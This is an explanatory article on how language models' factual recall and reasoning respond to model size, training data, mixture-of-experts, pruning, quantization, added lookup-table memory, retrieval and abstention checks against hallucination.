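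Other visual tests gave similar results. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people can solve, the best of eight models answered only 65.6 percent correctly, even with three tries. *StateSight* (2026), which tests spatial reasoning from pictures, found that the largest group of errors came from misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture.

Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model failed while carrying out a simple text procedure, and 111 of them came from the smallest and fastest models. In 42 of the 132 cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote a different final answer.

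## Interventions: parameters, data, added memory, search and abstention

Released models differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one resource. Researchers can learn more by training models that differ in only one respect, or by changing a finished model, and then testing facts and reasoning separately.

### Larger models or more text

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. With 6 × 10^18 operations, a developer could train 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or 200 million on 5 billion. Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (*Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, 2025) looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text for answering factual questions and for writing code. They trained models with between 40 million and 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets, the largest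 500 times the smallest, and measured each model's loss on the correct answers.

Compared with the usual split between model size and training text for general text, performance on factual questions benefited from a larger model, and performance on code benefited from more text. The researchers saw this on one group of tests and confirmed it on another. It fits the idea that extra parameters provide room for facts, while extra text provides more evidence about rules that a modest-sized model can already hold.

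The difference between factual questions and code could have come from the training text, because about 58 percent of it was rich in facts and only 20 percent was code. So Roberts and colleagues varied the share of factual text from 22 to 85 percent and the share of code from 11 to over 80 percent. Giving a skill a larger share of the text shifted its best split of compute between parameters and data toward more parameters. But at equal shares, factual questions still needed a larger model than code did. The best model sizes matched only when the text contained about 2.1 times as much code as factual material. The researchers had enough compute to run this check only at the smallest budget.

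Code is also an imperfect stand-in for rules, because a programmer has to remember many arbitrary names. Tests that covered less common programming languages favored larger models than tests in Python alone did, perhaps because the models had seen too little of those languages to compress them.

Developers usually choose a model's size by its loss on a sample of text, so the choice of sample affects the size they pick. Using web pages instead of code raised the estimated best size by over 30 percent at the smallest compute budget, and the estimates still differed by more than 10 percent at the three largest.

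### Extra experts

A mixture-of-experts model can gain parameters without using more of them for each token. Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, tested whether this helps recall and reasoning equally. For recall, they trained models on phone books of random five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, each number containing about 26.6 bits of information. They recorded the largest phone book from which a model could recite over 90 percent of the numbers. That size depended on the model's total parameters, however few were active. One model with 42 million active parameters beat an ordinary model ten times that size.

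In a test of reasoning, models trained on a million random graphs of 50 points had to find the shortest path between two points in new graphs. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

A theoretical argument suggests that this is because, in a memorizing task, the model can send each example to one expert, which has to store only its own share. To give n random inputs arbitrary labels, an ordinary one-layer transformer needs a number of parameters roughly proportional to n. A mixture of experts needs about as many in total, but only around √(nm) active ones, where m is the length of each input vector. For a million inputs of 100 numbers each, that is about 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring logarithmic factors.

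Finding a path is different because the attention layer has to compress information about many connections into one vector before any expert receives it. If the vector is too short, some of the information is lost and no expert can restore it. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs a minimum width for this task, however many experts it has. A chatbot has many layers and can write out intermediate steps, so the theorem doesn't set a limit on what chatbots can do.

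The researchers found the same division after training models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. Scores on factual questions followed total parameters, as they did in Li's comparison of released models. But on mathematics and common sense, mixtures of experts did worse than ordinary models with the same total. Above a certain size, they also had a larger gap between their scores on mathematics problems from the training data and their scores on new ones, which suggests that they had memorized more.

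Comparing models of equal total size puts the mixtures at a disadvantage, because they use much less computation. When Jelassi and colleagues instead compared models with equal loss on new text, the mixtures were better at facts and about as good at reasoning.

### Removing weights

Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least. Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, pruned models with 13 billion to 33 billion parameters and recorded how much they could delete before accuracy fell by 5 percent of its original value:

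| Task | Share of weights removed |
|---|---|
| Trivia questions, from memory | 30% |
| Web questions, from memory | 40% |
| Trivia questions, with a passage containing the answer | 50% |
| Search-engine questions, with a passage containing the answer | 60% |
| Learning to classify points from examples in the prompt | 60% |
| Questions with a passage that contradicts the real answer | 70% |

In the last task, the passage gave a made-up answer, and the model had to repeat it instead of the answer it had learned in training. It therefore couldn't succeed by recalling the fact. Smaller models trained from scratch showed the same pattern as pruned ones. As model size decreased, recall declined well before the ability to use information in the prompt.

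*UniComp* (2026) reports an apparently opposite result, in which pruning lowered reasoning scores more than knowledge scores. Llama-3.1-8B kept 83.7 percent of its score on knowledge tests and 40.2 percent on reasoning tests after one kind of pruning, and 92.3 and 47.0 percent after another.

Differences between the tests explain at least part of the conflict. The knowledge tests in *UniComp* are multiple choice, so guessing inflates the scores of damaged models, as it may have in Merullo and colleagues' tests. If the original model scored 65 percent on four-choice questions, correcting for guessing would lower retention from 83.7 percent to about 73 percent, still well above the figure for reasoning.

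A damaged model also has more chances to fail when the answer is long. If a problem takes 20 steps and any mistake spoils the answer, an error rate of 4.5 percent per step reduces accuracy to 40 percent. The tasks that survived pruning in Jin and colleagues' experiments needed only a short answer. A pruned model may therefore be able to apply a rule once but not reliably apply it 20 times in a row.

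Results also depend on which parts a developer removes. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), a Qwen model with two layers removed kept 88 to 95 percent of its score on grade-school mathematics problems and 69 to 95 percent of its score on a programming test, depending on how the researchers chose the layers.

### Rounding weights

Quantization, which rounds weights, usually does less harm than deleting them. All the quantized models in *UniComp*'s main comparison kept over 97 percent of their knowledge scores, although the Llama model did somewhat worse on hard reasoning and multilingual tasks.

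Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to 293 combinations of model and rounding method. Leaving out two finer settings, it has the form

−ln(accuracy above chance) ∝ N^−0.359 × (log2 B)^−1.067

where N is the number of parameters and B is the number of bits per weight. Going from 3 bits to 4 multiplies the left-hand side by 0.78, and so does doubling the number of parameters. The extra bit takes a third more storage, while doubling the parameters takes twice as much, so the extra bit is the better bargain. The formula doesn't extend to 2 bits, where the models did little better than guessing.

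Zhou and colleagues also fitted recall and reasoning separately. Reasoning was the most sensitive to precision, while recall was especially sensitive to the amount of sample text used to choose the rounding, perhaps because a small sample uses few of the weights that hold rare facts.

Better rounding methods can change these results. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a reasoning model on 120 problems and found that removing experts caused it to get stuck repeating itself, while going from 4 bits to 2 did not make this more likely.

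### A lookup table inside the model

Developers can also add a separate lookup table to a model. An ordinary transformer often uses several layers to work out what a name refers to. In one example, a model reading "Diana, Princess of Wales" represents the last word as a country in its first layers, then as part of a royal title, and as Diana only at the sixth layer. The result is the same every time, so a table could supply it directly.

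Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, built such a table at the Chinese company DeepSeek and called it Engram. At each position in the text, it works as follows:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A hash function, which is a fixed calculation, turns each sequence into row numbers in several tables.
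3. The module reads those rows and joins them into one vector, e. Training sets the numbers in the rows, as it does the model's other parameters.
4. It compares e with the model's current internal activity, h, to set a gate α between 0 and 1.
5. It adds the retrieved information, multiplied by α, to the model's activity, and the transformer carries on as usual.

With both vectors rescaled to a standard size, the gate is

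α = σ(h · W_K e / √d)

where W_K is a learned matrix, d is the length of the vectors and σ is again the S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If the retrieved rows don't suit the context, α is close to zero and the model ignores them.

The module needs hashing because a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows about 10^15 sequences of three, far too many for each to have its own row. Some sequences therefore have to share a row, but using several tables helps to tell them apart. Chorus, a similar module with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, uses a simple hash that illustrates this. It converts tokens 12 and 7 into the number 12 × 8,001 + 7 = 96,019. In a table of 1,000 rows, the pair goes to row 19, the remainder after dividing by 1,000. Tokens 12 and 1,007 give 97,019, which also leads to row 19. But in a table of 1,002 rows, the pairs go to rows 829 and 827, so the two tables together can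 distinguish them. Engram uses eight tables for each sequence length.

The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows from cheap memory before the model uses them. A 100-billion-parameter table slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by only 2.8 percent.

### Gains on facts and on reasoning

Cheng and colleagues compared a mixture-of-experts model with one in which a table of 5.7 billion parameters replaced some of the experts. Both had 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. A third model had a table of 18.5 billion parameters, which raised its total to 39.5 billion.

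| Test | No table | 5.7-billion table | 18.5-billion table |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU (mainly knowledge, multiple choice) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
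| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

The smaller table helped reasoning at least as much as recall, which seems to conflict with the idea that models use memory for facts and computation for rules. But the first two models had the same number of parameters, and so presumably similar capacity. If capacity limits recall, moving parameters from experts to a table should have little effect on recall, and the PopQA score hardly changed. Enlarging the table did add capacity, and both factual scores rose, while competition mathematics scores stayed level and programming scores fell. Cheng and colleagues think the largest model needed more training.

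The paper attributes the gains in reasoning to the work the table saves the model. Reasoning problems contain names and stock phrases, and a model can benefit from looking those up even if the answer isn't in the table. Activity in layer 5 of the model with the smaller table most resembled activity around layer 12 of the model without one, so the table seems to leave more layers free for the rest of the problem. The table also made it easier to find several items hidden in a long text, raising accuracy from 84.2 to 97.0 percent.

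The researchers then switched off the table in the finished model. The model kept only 29 to 44 percent of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93 percent on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of facts, but warn that removing a part the model has always relied on can disrupt it in other ways. Another possible explanation is that the table identifies "Alexander the Great" and the experts store what he did. Removing the table would then make those facts unreachable without erasing them. The table's keys are only two or three tokens long, so it is better suited to recognizing a name than to answering a whole question about it.

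An added memory table can't replace the rest of the model. At two compute budgets, loss was lowest when the table got 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. When the table got a larger share, the model had too few experts left for computation that depends on context.

In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) measured how many ordinary parameters each parameter in a Chorus table is worth, using models with 16 million to 349 million parameters trained on old Polish texts. Adding a table about as large as the model gave the smallest model the same loss as an ordinary model 1.34 times its size, and the largest the same loss as one 1.16 times its size. Each table parameter therefore lowered the loss as much as 0.31 ordinary parameters in the smallest model and 0.14 in the largest. A 47-million-parameter model whose table brought its total to over a billion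 parameters still had a higher loss than an ordinary model with 107 million.

Choosing the best learning rate separately for models with and without tables cut the measured benefit of tables by 34 to 54 percent, so studies that use one rate for both may overstate it. The benefit was measured by loss on general text and could be quite different for rare facts.

*Lngram* (2026) adds a memory that looks up patterns in a model's internal activity instead of its tokens, and reports gains mainly on tests of knowledge and common sense. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a bank of parameters arranged in levels, and the model fetches one small block from each level. If every block had a million parameters, four levels would hold about 70 billion, but the model would use only 4 million of them at a time. The most specialized blocks are active 65,536 times less often than the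 main model, so training on unrelated text rarely overwrites them. This helps them keep rare facts. Performance rose with the size of the bank.

### Facts kept outside the model

A model doesn't have to store a fact if it can look it up in a database or on the web. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) moves facts to an external database and trains the model to consult it. It concludes that looking up facts is easier to learn, and takes less memory, than remembering them. The facts remain arbitrary, but the procedure for finding them is a rule, so a model that has learned it can use the same few steps to look up a person who wasn't in its training data.

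Unlike more parameters, search can therefore supply a fact that was missing from the training data or correct one that has changed since, such as the name of a company's chief executive. It can also help when a model has stored a fact but can't recall it. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that even a small or heavily pruned model can use search results, since models could still read an answer from a passage at levels of pruning that impaired their recall of facts.

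The same ability creates new errors. The models that repeated a made-up answer from a passage did what the test required, but a user who wants the truth would count that answer as wrong. A search may return a page that is false, out of date or about someone else with the same name. Suppose a model can answer 60 percent of questions correctly from memory, search finds a correct page for 90 percent of them all, and the model always answers from the page. Accuracy rises to 90 percent. But if bad pages are equally likely whether or not the model could have answered from memory, 6 percent of all questions are ones it would have answered correctly without search and now gets wrong.

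Kalai and colleagues give the example of an unlisted birthday, which no search will find. When an answer isn't available anywhere, the only good response is to abstain.

### Charging for wrong answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers to the same question. *Why language models hallucinate* reports that an open-source model, asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, gave three different dates, all wrong. Two random guesses at a birthday match only about once in 365 tries, so disagreement is a useful warning that the model is guessing.

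Kalai and colleagues turned this into a check and tried it on SimpleQA. A model answers twice, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first. Otherwise it says "I don't know". The following percentages, worked out from the published scores, show what happened when the questions didn't mention scoring:

| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
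|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones from every model, yet it lowered every model's accuracy. Accuracy gives no credit for replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know", so only the lost right answers count. If a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, the check changes the score by

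L × (share of wrong answers removed) − (share of right answers removed)

For GPT-5, the check changes the score by 0.30L − 0.07, where L is the penalty in points. It lowers the score when there is no penalty and raises it when L is above about 0.23. A penalty slightly above half a point would have made the check worthwhile for all four models.

The researchers also ran an "open rubric" version, which told the models how each question would be scored. They tested penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. With a penalty of L, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), so the thresholds were 0, 50, 75 and 90 percent. The prompts expressed each penalty as an equivalent reward for abstaining, so a penalty of 3 became a reward of 75 percent of the credit for a right answer.

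| Model | Penalty 1, unstated, no check | Penalty 1, stated, no check | Penalty 1, stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Telling the models the penalty helped even without the check, because they could abstain on their own. At a penalty of 1, the check improved scores whether or not the models were told the penalty.

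With a stated penalty of zero, the check also scored one or two points higher, but with a different procedure. Because abstaining could only lose points, the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. The check helped at both penalties, but it can't catch an error that a model makes twice. GPT-5's checked answers from the version without stated scoring would have scored about −0.84 at a penalty of 9. Guo and Li's theory predicts this kind of error when a model lacks the memory to tell a false statement from a stored fact.

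Abstaining can also hide knowledge. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions at first, but only 1.5 percent when told that wrong answers would not be penalized. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent, above o4-mini's 20.2 percent, but its error rate rose from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have answered wrongly.

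Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely say how much a wrong answer would matter to them. A chatbot would have to infer this from the request. For example, a wrong guess matters much less in a pub quiz than in a question about how many people an elevator can carry.
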